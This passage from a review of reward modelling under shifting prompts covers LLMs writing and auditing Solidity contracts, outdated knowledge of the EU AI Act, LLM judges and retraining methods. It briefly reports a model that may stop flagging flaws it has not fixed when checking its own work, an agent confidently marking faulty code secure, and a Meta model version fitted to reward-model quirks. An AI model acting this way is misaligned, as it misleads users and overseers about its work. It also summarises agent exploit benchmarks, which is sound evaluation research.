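Both versions of the code compile and pass a simple test that deposits 1 ether, withdraws it and checks that the balance is zero. To reveal the flaw, the test has to use a caller that asks for a second withdrawal while it is receiving the first, and then check that the caller got back no more than it deposited. A broader test makes many calls in different orders and checks that the contract always holds at least as much money as the total of its customers' balances. Slither, a program that searches code for known patterns without running it, can also flag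 code that makes a payment before updating the records.

### How well models write Solidity

Two benchmarks that ask models to write single functions give very different impressions. *SolEval* (Peng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,125 functions from nine software projects and tests the models' replacements. *Towards Automated Smart Contract Generation* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2025) introduces SolBench, which uses 28,825 functions from published contracts. SolBench runs the original function and the model's version on the same random inputs and checks that they behave alike. The table shows results on the first attempt. For SolBench, the models were given about 4,000 tokens of the preceding code as context.

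| Model | SolEval: compiled | SolEval: passed | SolBench: compiled | SolBench: passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 33.3% | 9.1% | 83.1% | 82.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 38.0% | 7.2% | 89.2% | 88.9% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 53.4% | 21.7% | 93.1% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | – | – | 96.0% | 95.7% |

GPT-4o mini passed 89% of SolBench but only 7% of SolEval, so neither score means much without a description of the task. Nearly every function that compiled on SolBench also passed, compared with only about a fifth of GPT-4o mini's compiled functions on SolEval.

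SolBench seems to measure mainly whether the prompt includes the names the model needs. Without the surrounding code, GPT-4o mini passed only 38.9% of the tasks, mostly because it used names the contract didn't define. With 32,000 tokens of context, GPT-5 mini reached 97.2%. But Chen, Qin and colleagues call the tasks relatively simple, and their filtering removed about 90% of the functions that depend on data stored on the blockchain. They argue that the benchmark is still representative because the filter affected every type of contract about equally. However, a withdrawal function depends on stored balances, so the filter probably removed most functions like the two above.

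Random inputs could also miss reentrancy if no simulated caller calls back when it receives money. *SolContractEval* (2025) objects more broadly that random inputs and hand-written tests can both miss problems that arise in real use.

Whole contracts are much harder for small models. Three models of about 7 billion parameters remained unreliable after Chen, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned them on 4,376 contracts, each paired with a description. Before fine-tuning, almost none of the contracts they wrote compiled. Afterwards, 31.3% of Qwen2.5-Coder's compiled, 8.8% of CodeLlama's and 6.8% of DeepSeek-Coder's. These rates may be somewhat too low, because the test used a single compiler version and didn't always supply the other files a contract needed. But syntax errors caused more than 70% of the failures for CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder, and a different set-up wouldn't fix those.

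Compiled code can still be unsafe. In SolEval, Slither reported a serious flaw in 21.5% of GPT-4o's functions and 34.0% of GPT-4o mini's. The lowest rate, 10.6%, came from a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 that passed only 2.1% of the tests. Slither normally needs code that compiles, and only 6.4% of that model's first attempts did, so its low rate is probably weak evidence that its code is safer.

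Goel and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write 9,000 contracts, then check them for flaws and revise them. According to the model's own checks, the share with a flaw of at least medium severity fell from 45.9% to 13.4%. These checks found 75% fewer problems per contract after revision, while the static analyzer Slither found 44% fewer. Some of Slither's warnings concern harmless coding habits, so the true improvement could be larger than 44%, but the 75% figure may be too high because a model checking its own work may stop flagging a flaw it hasn't fixed. *Evaluating the Vulnerability Landscape of LLM-Generated Smart Contracts* (2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude Sonnet and concluded that developers shouldn't publish such contracts without a thorough audit.

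### How well models find and fix flaws

An exploit is strong evidence that a model has understood a flaw, because a program can check whether the exploit makes money. Xiao and colleagues built SCONE-bench from 405 contracts that people attacked between 2020 and 2025. Models worked as agents, with tools for running code, on a simulated copy of the blockchain. They had eight attempts at each contract and had to end with a profit. Together, ten models exploited 207 of the contracts.

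Some of the older attacks may have been in the models' training data. On contracts attacked after that data ended, the success rate rose from 2% to 55.9% within a year. Claude Opus 4.5 alone exploited 13 of the 20 contracts attacked after its training data ended.

In February 2026, OpenAI and two blockchain companies, Paradigm and OtterSec, released EVMbench, which covers 120 flaws from 40 past audits. In *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) report the original results and add their own, including some on 22 real attacks that happened after all the tested models had been released. The table gives the best result by a single agent in each test.

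| Test | Flaws found | Flaws exploited |
|---|---|---|
| EVMbench, original results | 45.6% | 72.2% of a selected subset |
| EVMbench, tests by Peng, Wu and Zhou | 47.5% | 61.1% of a selected subset |
| Attacks after mid-February 2026 | 65.0% | 0% |
| SCONE-bench, attacks after training data ended | – | 65.0% |

The original EVMbench experiments also tested repairs. GPT-5.2 repaired 90.2% of the flaws when given a hint about which mechanism was broken, so finding a flaw was harder for it than fixing one.

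Peng, Wu and Zhou ran five agents on 22 attacks, and none of the 110 attempts made a profit within six hours. This is hard to reconcile with SCONE-bench, on which Xiao and colleagues had a model that exploited 13 of 20 contracts. Ability alone can't explain the difference, since Peng, Wu and Zhou tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. The set-ups differed a lot. Xiao and colleagues gave their agents the contract's code and balances, a million units of the blockchain's currency to start with, and a tool for finding good trades, while Peng, Wu and Zhou made theirs look up the state of the blockchain and obtain the tokens they needed. The attacks Peng, Wu and Zhou used were also newer and may have been harder to reproduce.

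Another problem with EVMbench is that nobody could exploit at least four of its "high severity" flaws in practice, according to OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits contracts. This has little effect on the scores. Even if Claude Opus 4.6 had missed all four, removing them would raise its result only from 47.5% to 49.1%. The lack of a penalty for false alarms matters more, because an auditor who has to check hundreds of them may not save any time.

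The kinds of flaw that agents found are more informative than the averages. Agents did best on well-known patterns, such as simple reentrancy or a function that doesn't check who is calling it. In one audit, all 26 combinations of model and tools found a flaw of this type. Agents struggled with subtle rounding errors and with flaws that depend on how several contracts interact. No agent found either flaw in a project called Sequence, and Claude Opus 4.6 explicitly marked the faulty part as secure, a confident error that might lead a user to publish the contract.

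All the models in these tests had come out by February 2026, and stronger ones have followed. Models can improve quickly between versions. On EVMbench, Gemini 3 Pro found 16.7% of the flaws, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, released three months later, found 35.0%.

### Rarer languages

Vyper is a contract language that resembles Python and has far fewer labelled examples of flaws than Solidity. *Zero-Shot Vulnerability Detection in Low-Resource Smart Contracts Through Solidity-Only Training* (Hu, Zeng and Luo, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 on whole Vyper contracts, describing a flaw and asking whether it was there. The model caught 48% of the reentrancy flaws and wrongly flagged 41% of the safe contracts. Flagging 41% of all contracts at random would catch 41% of the flaws, so GPT-4.1 did only slightly better than guessing. When the flaw was reliance on predictable "random" numbers, it did no better than guessing,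 flagging 44% of both the flawed and the safe contracts.

Vyper may not be why GPT-4.1 did badly. Hu, Zeng and Luo don't give its results on matching Solidity contracts, and it might have done badly on those too. It is also an older model, and it had no tools.

Their own detector is clearer evidence that knowledge can carry over between contract languages. They first converted all the code into a simpler common form to make the languages look more alike. They then trained the detector on unlabelled contracts in both Solidity and Vyper, followed by labelled flaws in Solidity only. It missed 13% of the reentrancy flaws in Solidity and 15% of those in Vyper, and wrongly flagged 9% of the safe Solidity contracts and 13% of the safe Vyper ones. The small difference is encouraging for developers who have many examples in one language and few in another, although this was a specialised detector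 rather than a chatbot.

Code in a rare programming language can still be easy to check. Move, a smart contract programming language that first appeared in 2020, has a built-in language for stating what must be true before and after a function runs. *Agentic Specification Generator for Move Programs* (2025) describes a tool that uses language models to write these statements for existing contracts. A program can then check each contract against its statements, even if few people can read the code.

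### Can reward models and LLM judges tell good contracts from bad ones?

We found no published test of a reward model on contract code. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) tests reward models and LLM judges on ordinary programming, and *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) studies LLM judges' biases there, but neither covers smart contracts.

*SmartEval* comes closest. Its judge, GPT-4o mini, graded contracts against a written description for their functions, names, logic and general code quality. It gave an average of 81.5 out of 100 to contracts it had written itself and 73.3 to the experts' contracts. Goel and colleagues explain that the model follows the description literally, while experts combine functions or choose designs that use less gas. They acknowledge that the grading penalises some valid and often better designs.

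The grading rules affect the result. In a sample of 300 contracts, the judge had instructions to accept different names and designs that did the same job. The gap was 6.6 points, and the experts scored higher on one of the five criteria, the handling of a contract's successive stages. The remaining gap could reflect a difference in how well the contracts follow the description, or a judge's preference for code like its own.

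Goel and colleagues also compared the judge with three doctoral students, who graded 30 of the generated contracts. Their average was 81.9, which is 0.3 points from the judge's average. But the judge's average covers all 9,000 generated contracts, and two averages can match even if the students and the judge disagree about individual contracts. The students didn't grade any of the experts' contracts, so we can't tell from their scores whether the judge was right to prefer the generated ones.

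LLM judges do much better when they already have the answer. On EVMbench, a judge reads a description of a known flaw and decides whether an agent's report identifies it. GPT-5.2 accepted all 120 reports that were essentially right and wrongly accepted one of 120 that weren't. The task is mostly to compare two texts, so a judge could do it without being able to find the flaw in the code.

*The Deception Delta* (2026) tests whether models can spot hidden mechanisms that drain users' money, and it also gives its judges the answer. The judges separate models that miss the mechanism from those that describe it correctly but dismiss it as harmless. A developer would need to fix these two failures differently, because only the first is a failure to understand the code.

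### Is the subject still unfamiliar?

Solidity is no longer a good example of a subject unfamiliar to the strongest models. The Stack, a public collection of code, has a Solidity section, which supports the earlier guess that models learn about contracts from pretraining. OpenAI helped build EVMbench, and Anthropic supported the work on SCONE-bench, so neither company is likely to have overlooked smart contracts in its later training. The withdrawal example involves one of the best-known flaws in the field, and frontier agents now reliably catch simple cases of it.

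The example still applies to small models, which struggled even after fine-tuning to write contracts that compile. It may also apply to reward models, since these can be much smaller than the frontier models people use; Rufus-Air's, for instance, had 8 billion parameters. A developer could therefore have a language model that updates the balance first and a reward model that scores the version with more comments higher. Rewards from compilers and well-chosen tests can avoid this problem.

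Frontier models are more likely to be unfamiliar with a particular application than with the language it is written in. Much contract code is copied. Chen, Qin and colleagues extracted 2.6 million functions from published contracts and found only about 343,000 different ones. A model has probably seen many versions of a standard token contract, but a trading application launched last month may have its own rules for prices, fees and permissions. The flaws that every agent missed tended to depend on rules like these.

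## What do rules on AI-generated content show about a subject that keeps changing?

Governments and online platforms are writing rules for text, images, sound and video made with AI. The rules cover who must label a deepfake (a realistic fake made with AI), whether a generator must add a watermark or other mark that software can detect, and what people may generate. A user might ask a chatbot whether an advert needs a label, or why a platform removed a video.

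Few questions about these rules can be checked automatically, whereas a compiler and a good set of tests can settle many questions about a smart contract. A program can look up a deadline or detect a watermark, but it can't decide whether a company has taken "reasonable and adequate" measures to stop people misusing its image generator. That is one of the tests in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the EU's main AI law, the AI Act. Its preamble ties adequate measures to the state of the art, so a filter that is adequate today may become inadequate when better ones appear, even if the law's wording stays the same.

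Answers also vary by place. For instance, the amended Act bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, but makes an exception that depends on national law and can cover police investigations. Platforms can also remove content that the law allows.

A new rule tends to cause prompt shift and concept shift together, because people start asking about it just as it changes the right answers to some older questions.

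### A deadline that moved

The European Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, and it came into force on 27 July 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU Rewrites the AI Act's Clock and Bans Nudification Tools* (2026). It postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk AI systems in areas such as employment and border management from August 2026 to December 2027. It also banned "nudification" apps, which make realistic nude or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

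A smaller change provides a good test question. Suppose a company that has sold an image generator in the EU since March 2026 asks whether its images must already carry a machine-readable mark.

| When the company asks | Original AI Act | Amended AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | No, from 2 August 2026 | (not yet in force) |
| October 2026 | Yes | No, from 2 December 2026 |
| After 2 December 2026 | Yes | Yes |

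The extra four months apply only to generators that were on the market before 2 August. A company that launched one in September had to mark its images from the start.

A model whose training text ended in early 2026 would probably answer the October question with "yes, since 2 August", because that was the date in the Act. It might instead give a proposed date that never became law. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reports that the Commission proposed 2 February 2027, and the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that MEPs favoured 2 November 2026. After 2 December, the model would be right to answer "yes" but would still give the wrong starting date.

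A reward model could reinforce the error. Suppose that in spring 2026 labellers correctly preferred an answer giving August to one giving December. Those labels now train the reward model to prefer the wrong answer. Adding a few new comparisons wouldn't fix this. If 90 old comparisons favour August, 10 new ones favour December, and nothing in the prompts shows the date, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the reward model scores August $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ points higher, which gives it a 90% chance of winning. The new comparisons would have to outnumber the old ones before the reward model preferred December, unless the developer removed the old ones or added dates to the prompts.

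A labeller without legal training could get this wrong even after checking. The right answer for October rests on Article 111(4), which the Omnibus added. A labeller who looks for it in the 2024 text won't find it, and may conclude that the model invented the citation. The outdated answer rests on Article 50(2), which is in the 2024 text.

The same labeller would probably do better on nudification apps, because most people would expect a law on AI to ban them. But they would have marked "banned under the AI Act" as correct in November too, when the ban didn't yet apply. The law's wording was the same in November and December, so even a labeller with the current text has to read the clause on dates.

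All this is a prediction from how training works, not a measurement. The measurements that come closest concern other laws.

### How often models apply outdated law

*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tested models on German statutes that had changed after the models' training data ended. In one question, a tenant objects to an eviction notice by email in February 2025. Until the end of 2024, the law required a signed letter, so the objection would have been invalid. Since 1 January 2025, an email has been enough.

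A language model wrote questions about recent amendments, and legal experts kept the 115 that they judged sound and whose answers depended on the amendment. The models answered from memory, with web search, or with a retrieval system that took the date from the question and searched only the provisions in force on that date. Another language model graded the answers, and its grades agreed well with a legal expert's on a sample of 192 answers.

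| | Memory | Web search | Date-filtered retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1: right outcome | 40% | 47% | 83% |
| ChatGPT-5.1: fully correct reasoning | 0% | 3% | 46–50% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7: right outcome | 24% | 63% | 83–87% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7: fully correct reasoning | 0% | 17% | 50–51% |

(The ranges cover two ways of finding the relevant provisions, which worked about equally well.)

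When answering from memory, neither model gave a fully correct line of reasoning on any question. Many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, so a model can get the final answer right by luck, as the outdated model did on image marks after 2 December. A developer who graded only the final answers would overestimate how much current law the models had learned.

The instructions also gave the models a fixed sentence to use when they had too little information. ChatGPT-5.1 never used it. Claude Sonnet 3.7 used it 22 times out of 115, and when it did answer, it got the outcome right only about 30% of the time. These results aren't reassuring, and they provide some of the evidence on confident errors that was missing from the earlier experiments on prompt shift.

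Every question in the set depends on a recent change, so these percentages don't apply to legal questions in general. The models are also no longer current. A newer model will have the German amendments of early 2025 in its training data, but it will have the same problem with any change made after that data ends.

Newer training data may not be enough either. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested chatbots on 60 cases in Indian contract law, including ten about changes to the law since 2018. GPT-5.2 got everything right in two categories of settled law but scored only 70% on the cases about the changes, while Perplexity scored 60% and Meta AI 50%. The main amendment was years old, so the models' training data very likely covered it. The paper suggests that decades of earlier judgments outweighed the amendment. Ten cases is a small sample, and the newer law may be harder, but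 the answers tended to repeat the reasoning from before the amendment.

If that explanation is right, models may adapt slightly more easily to changes in the rules on AI-generated content, because there is much less old commentary to outweigh. But outdated commentary is still accumulating. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial guide to the amended Act, warns that most guidance still describes the text from before July.

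### How far current text closes the gap

Retrieval with a date filter closed most of the gap in outcomes for both of Prior and colleagues' models, much more than web search did. In a smaller test, accuracy dropped substantially when they removed the date filter, so the system has to find both the right provision and the right version of it.

Web search also did worse when a question needed older law. On 113 questions about events before an amendment, ChatGPT-5.2 got 50% of outcomes right from memory, 47% with web search and 73% with date-filtered retrieval. This matters for AI rules because a company may ask in 2027 whether an unmarked image from November 2026 broke the law. Training a model to forget the old deadline would make it worse at answering that question.

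An official page can mislead a model too. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced on 3 August that new transparency rules had started to apply the day before, and that AI-generated content must carry machine-readable marks. If a search tool returned only that passage, a model would tell our company in October that it was already late. To answer correctly, the model would also need the provision on generators already on sale.

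A model can find the right text and still reach the wrong conclusion. About half of the answers with date-filtered retrieval still had some fault in their reasoning. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test based on Thai court cases, gave 13 open models the sections of law that the court had relied on, and only about six in ten answers reached the court's verdict. The paper found that starting from a stronger model and searching the law in force improved results the most. Further training on Thai or legal text mostly helped little.

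### Tests of the AI Act itself

*Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) tested eight systems, five of them built for legal or compliance work, on 110 questions about the AI Act. Each question had a checklist of up to five points, and an LLM judge decided whether an answer covered them.

Depending on the system, answers covered every point on 63% to 90% of the questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 89% both with web search and with excerpts retrieved from the Act, better than three of the five specialist systems. Virgolin and colleagues didn't test GPT-5.5 without web search or excerpts, so we can't tell how much the retrieved text helped.

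Tone indicated almost nothing about correctness. The judge found the language professional and clear in 99.2% of its verdicts, and even the system that fully answered only 63% of the questions passed on tone 97% of the time. A reward model that relied on tone could hardly distinguish these systems.

The most commonly failed question shows how a strict answer key can reward overconfidence. The question is whether an AI system counts as high-risk if it only organises information or removes duplicates for one of the sensitive uses listed in the Act. Under the key, only a clear "no" passes. Each of the eight systems answered twice, and the judge marked each answer three times. Of those 48 verdicts, 45 were fails, including some on answers that began "not necessarily". But the exemption for such narrow tasks doesn't apply to systems that profile people, so "not necessarily" looks more accurate.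 Virgolin and colleagues mention this exception themselves, in a sample conversation that they showed to the systems in half of the runs. They also acknowledge that the criterion may partly reflect the annotator's preference. A reward model trained on such grades would learn to penalise a justified qualification.

The answer key has also gone out of date. Virgolin and colleagues fixed it to the law as of 1 May 2026, and testing continued until about mid-August, after the Omnibus came into force. At least three of their published questions are affected:

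- One asks what Article 10(5) allows. The Omnibus deleted that paragraph and moved a broader version of it to Article 4a.
- One concerns high-risk systems already in use before 2 August 2026. The cut-off date is now December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.
- One asks how to certify an industrial robot. The Omnibus moved machinery to a different part of the Act, so most of the Act's duties no longer apply to it directly.

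A system that searched the web and correctly described the new law could therefore lose marks. Virgolin and colleagues state the cut-off date clearly and present the benchmark as a test of the original text, which it still is. But someone could mistakenly reuse the questions next year as a test of current law.

Their check of the LLM judge wouldn't reveal this problem. A human reviewer agreed with the judge on all 50 sampled verdicts, but both assessed only whether an answer met the listed criteria, not whether the criteria were still correct.

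### Judges that trust an incomplete list

A developer could give an LLM judge a list of amendments and ask it to catch answers that cite outdated law, but this works well only if the list is complete. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested this idea in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* They used the documents that define internet standards because the publisher's record of which document replaced which supplies reliable answers. The result therefore applies to law only by analogy.

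Shah and colleagues gave each judge an answer that cited a replaced document, along with the titles, dates and summaries of that document and its replacement. In some runs they also gave the judge a line from a record of replacements. They had deleted the entries for 24 of the 48 replacements, so the record wrongly listed those old documents as still in force.

| Judge | Outdated citations caught from the texts alone | Caught with the faulty record |
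|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

Every judge did worse with the record than without it. When the record was correct, the judges caught nearly everything, but a simple lookup would have done the same. Warning the judges that the record might be incomplete helped all of them except Gemma recover most of the catches they had lost. The warning also brought back false alarms about documents that newer ones had updated but not replaced.

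Those false alarms are relevant here because the Omnibus updates the AI Act without replacing it. Judges raised them only when the two documents had nearly identical titles. But Shah and colleagues tested only the replacement of whole documents, and an answer about AI rules is more likely to be wrong because a single paragraph was amended. To catch that error, the judge would have to compare the two versions of the paragraph, and the summaries in this test would rarely be detailed enough.

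### Applying a rule written in the prompt

Platforms often want a model to apply a rule instead of explaining it. They can put the text of the rule in the prompt, followed by the post or video description that the model should judge. When the rule changes, the platform can replace the text without retraining the model. This avoids outdated knowledge, as long as someone keeps the text current.

However, the model's decisions can depend on how the rule is worded. In *Policy-as-Prompt*, Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o mini a music platform's content rules and asked it to classify users' requests for playlists. They rewrote the rules in several styles while keeping the meaning as close as possible. Accuracy was highest when the rules were set out in sections and bullet points, and lowest when they were wordy. Switching between plain text and formats such as JSON also changed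 the results.

Accuracy was almost the same with two versions of the rules, 78.90% with altered punctuation and 78.97% with concise wording, but they differed in which requests were judged correctly. With error rates of about 21% each, the two versions could in principle disagree on anywhere from none of the requests to 42% of them. A platform that shortened its rules and checked only average accuracy would see almost no change, even though some users would find that the system now rejected requests it had previously accepted.

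Adding detail and examples to the rules raised average accuracy, but the effect varied between categories, so a platform that adds a paragraph on deepfakes should also recheck its decisions on hate speech. These findings come from moderation in general and from a small model that was cheap even in early 2025. Stronger models may be less sensitive to wording, which a platform can test by running two versions of its rules on the same posts.

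Following a written rule perfectly doesn't help with content that the rule's writers didn't foresee. In *When Rules Fall Short*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe this problem at TikTok, where they work. One of their examples is AI-generated videos in which food takes on human form, often with scenes and sounds of someone eating it. TikTok had a rule against disturbing content, but none of the types it listed covered these videos. Updating the rules by hand often took several months, while imitations of a new video can flood the platform within days.

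Yu and colleagues built an agent, based on a model that can process video, to find such gaps. It first judges a video by a rule's purpose rather than its exact wording. For clickbait, for example, it checks whether viewers' interest is genuine and whether the video misleads them. It then sets aside videos that the written rule already covers and groups the rest as variants of a known problem or as new problems. Finally, it drafts a new or revised rule for each group.

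In tests on two kinds of problem content, the agent beat the best fine-tuned model by 26 and 22 points on F1, a score from 0 to 100 that penalises both misses and false alarms. In a live experiment, the agent's rules reduced views of videos with the new problems by about 15%. Yu and colleagues don't report separate results for AI-generated videos, so most of this evidence is also about moderation in general.

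People still have to review the agent's drafts because its early steps sometimes let through ordinary videos, and a rule based on those could ban content nobody meant to ban.

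## What can be done once prompts have shifted?

The most direct fix is to collect the new prompts, have people compare answers to them, and train the model again. Meta has done this repeatedly for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the underlying model. Meta released eight of them to the public between August 2024 and April 2025, about one every five weeks.

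In each round, Meta samples recent conversations, has annotators rank alternative answers, trains a new reward model on the rankings, and uses it to train the next language model. It then gives the new model to about 10% of users for a week and compares them with another 10% who keep the old one. Seven of the eight public versions increased engagement. The best results were a rise of 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much they used them. (People can enjoy a wrong answer, so these gains don't show that retraining would fix a model's mistakes about tax law.)

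Version 12 was the exception. Its reward model preferred the new answers to the previous version's on 70.7% of user prompts, well above the usual 50 to 65%, but on only 43.7% of prompts from Meta's internal testers. When users tried it, one engagement measure stayed flat and the other fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues conclude that version 12 had been fitted to the reward model's quirks on user prompts. They now aim for a win rate of about 60% and treat a large gap between the win rates on the two sets of prompts as a warning.

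### Which prompts to label

If 1% of prompts are about smart contracts, a random sample of 1,000 will include about ten of them. A developer who has found the subject by clustering can instead draw 200 prompts from that cluster and 800 from everything else.

Nie and colleagues also limit repetition. They remove prompts whose embeddings nearly match, cap each character at 3% of the sample, and reserve at least 10% for the start of conversations. A similar cap on templates would have kept the automated bursts in WildChat from crowding out other users' prompts.

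When choosing prompts for reinforcement learning, developers favour those whose answers get low or widely varying scores, because the model has most to learn from them. On an unfamiliar subject, however, scores may vary widely only because some answers are more polished than others. The prompts most worth sending to human labellers can therefore be the worst to train on with the old reward model. It is safer to have people compare the answers first, update the reward model with their judgements, and only then use those prompts for reinforcement learning.

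When a reward model is retrained in rounds, it can learn from earlier comparisons as well as new ones. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this over four rounds, each with comparisons on 1,000 prompts, using a small language model and a larger reward model standing in for human judges. Training the reward model on all the comparisons so far worked much better than using only the latest ones or a sample of fixed size. It also takes more computation each round, since the fourth reward model trains on four times as much data as the first. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained.

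The experiment drew all its prompts from one collection, so it tested response shift. After a concept shift, such as the EU's change of deadline for marking AI images, a developer has to delete the outdated comparisons or label them with their dates before pooling the rest.

### What retraining can undo

Training on new prompts can make a model worse at things it learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) measured this forgetting for learned preferences. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on comparisons for one goal and then for another, and tested the first goal after each stage. The table gives the share of test pairs on which the model favoured the better answer more strongly than it did before the first stage, so 50% means no overall effect.

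| Dataset | Order of training | First goal, after stage 1 | First goal, after stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmless, then helpful | 67.0% | 61.4% |
| HH-RLHF | Helpful, then harmless | 66.1% | 55.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity, then coherence | 86.1% | 80.1% |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence, then verbosity | 66.0% | 57.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmless, then helpful | 95.6% | 95.9% |

With HH-RLHF, later training on harmlessness erased about two-thirds of the gain in helpfulness, while with PKU-SafeRLHF, harmlessness did not decline. The results of training on one goal alone might have predicted this difference. In HH-RLHF, training on either goal made the model worse at the other, whereas in PKU-SafeRLHF, training on helpfulness raised the harmlessness figure to 73.5%. A developer could try a short training run on only the new comparisons and check whether performance on the old ones drops.

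Bhandari and colleagues also checked whether training for the two goals moved the model's weights in opposite directions. The updates for the two goals were nearly unrelated, so the forgetting probably came from a more indirect drift in the weights.

Adding a technical subject may do less damage than adding a competing preference. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) trained models with verifiers, first on maths and then on code. The code stage raised one model's coding score from 44.4% to 51.8% and changed its scores on two maths competitions by a point or less. Wang and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning preserves old skills because the model keeps writing its own answers, so useful old habits continue to appear and be rewarded. In supervised fine-tuning, old examples disappear from the training data unless the developer puts them back.

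Gains from verifiers can still fade. One stage of *Rufus-Air* raised the model's score on a test of software repairs from 65.6% to 67.8%, but after two more stages the finished model was back at 65.6%. A two-point change on such a test could be noise, though.

The usual protection is replay, mixing old examples into each new round of training. Nie and colleagues keep Meta's original Llama 3.1 fine-tuning data in the mix for this reason. Replay requires a company to store old prompts, which may conflict with its privacy promises to users. *LifeAlign* (2025) reports that a model retains more than with existing methods when training concentrates on new or uncertain preferences and consolidates what the model learned before. The method still needs stored examples, and the paper includes no test in a live product.

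A developer can also stop damage from building up by starting each round of training from the same earlier version of the model. *Qwen-CUA* (2026), which describes a model that operates computers, does this with a refreshed mix of examples, including new demonstrations of tasks that the last version failed. Wolf and colleagues also found that restarting was reliable, while models that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. However, restarting means repeating much of the training each time.

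Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, survey continual training and find that updating a model's preferences is the least studied form of it. They distinguish forgetting, in which a model accidentally loses good behavior, from conflict, in which two norms that apply at the same time disagree. Most methods address only forgetting. A change in the law poses a different problem, because the developer wants the model to stop giving the old answer to questions about the present but still give it to questions about the period before the change.

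### Reweighting the old data

New comparisons cost money and take time, so a developer might first reweight the old ones, using the standard correction for covariate shift. Let $p(x)$ be how often a prompt $x$ occurs in the fine-tuning data, $q(x)$ how often it occurs in current traffic, and $\ell(x)$ the loss on it. Then

$$\sum_x q(x)\,\ell(x) \;=\; \sum_x p(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,\ell(x).$$

The left side is the average loss on current traffic. The right side is an average over the old data, with each example's loss multiplied by the importance weight, $q(x)/p(x)$. Exact prompts rarely repeat, so a developer would estimate this ratio for clusters or categories of prompts.

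Large weights make the training data less informative. Suppose ten of 10,000 old comparisons concern a subject that now makes up 5% of traffic. Each of the ten gets a weight of 50, and the others get about 0.95. A standard formula for the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, gives about 2,900, so the weighted average is roughly as noisy as one over 2,900 equally weighted comparisons. The reward model also learns the whole subject from ten examples, along with any mistakes the labellers made in them.

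When the old data has no prompts on the subject, $p(x) = 0$ for those prompts and the right side has no term for them, so no choice of weights can help. Reweighting also keeps the old labels, so it can't correct for a concept shift.

Weights become more useful once the developer has collected new prompts. In the sample with 200 prompts on smart contracts and 800 on everything else, a weight of 0.05 for the first group and 1.24 for the second restores the proportions of real traffic. The developer gets enough examples to learn the subject and can still estimate average quality correctly.

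*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* applies importance weighting to response shift. As training changes the language model, the method retrains the reward model on the original comparisons, with more weight on answers that the current model is likely to write. For a pair of answers $y^+$ and $y^-$, the weight is

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(y^+ \mid x)\;\pi_{\text{now}}(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y^+ \mid x)\;\pi_{\text{old}}(y^- \mid x)},$$

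where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model that wrote the answers and $\pi_{\text{now}}$ is the model in training. The full ratio also has the probability of the prompt above and below the line, where it cancels. The method therefore assumes that the prompts stay the same and can't correct for prompt shift. It does avoid the problem of missing data in a formal sense, because a language model gives every possible answer some probability, however tiny.

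A larger reward model scored a one-billion-parameter model's summaries of Reddit posts above the reference summaries 73.6% of the time with this method and 62.9% of the time with ordinary training. Gains on short chatbot answers were only three or four points.

The weights may not be the main source of the method's improvement. To keep them stable, the paper raises them to the power 0.001, so a pair of answers that has become a million times more likely gets a weight of about 1.014. The method also changes the KL penalty to measure distance from a recent version of the model instead of the original one. In a comparison with one run per method, ordinary training won 59.6% of the time and the full method won 71.7%. The new penalty without reweighting won 67.5%, which is about two-thirds of the improvement.

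### Matching prompts to rewards

If the reward model can't judge some prompts, a developer can avoid bad scores by leaving those prompts out of the training stage that uses it. Wang and colleagues did this after unfamiliar prompts made training unstable. But training no longer directly improves answers to the excluded prompts, so they need another source of reward.

In *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), a reward model scores answers to general prompts in several languages, while fixed rules check the answers to maths and science problems. For maths and science, the developer therefore needs a correct answer to compare against, rather than a reward model that can score answers in those subjects.

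*Rufus-Air* reports results for several such stages. Training on maths, puzzles and science questions with checkable answers raised the model's score on graduate-level science questions from 68.2% to 73.5%. Its scores on two maths competitions, which were already around 90%, fell by less than three points. A later stage of training, which ran the model's programs against tests, raised its score on competitive programming from 68.6% to 75.9%.

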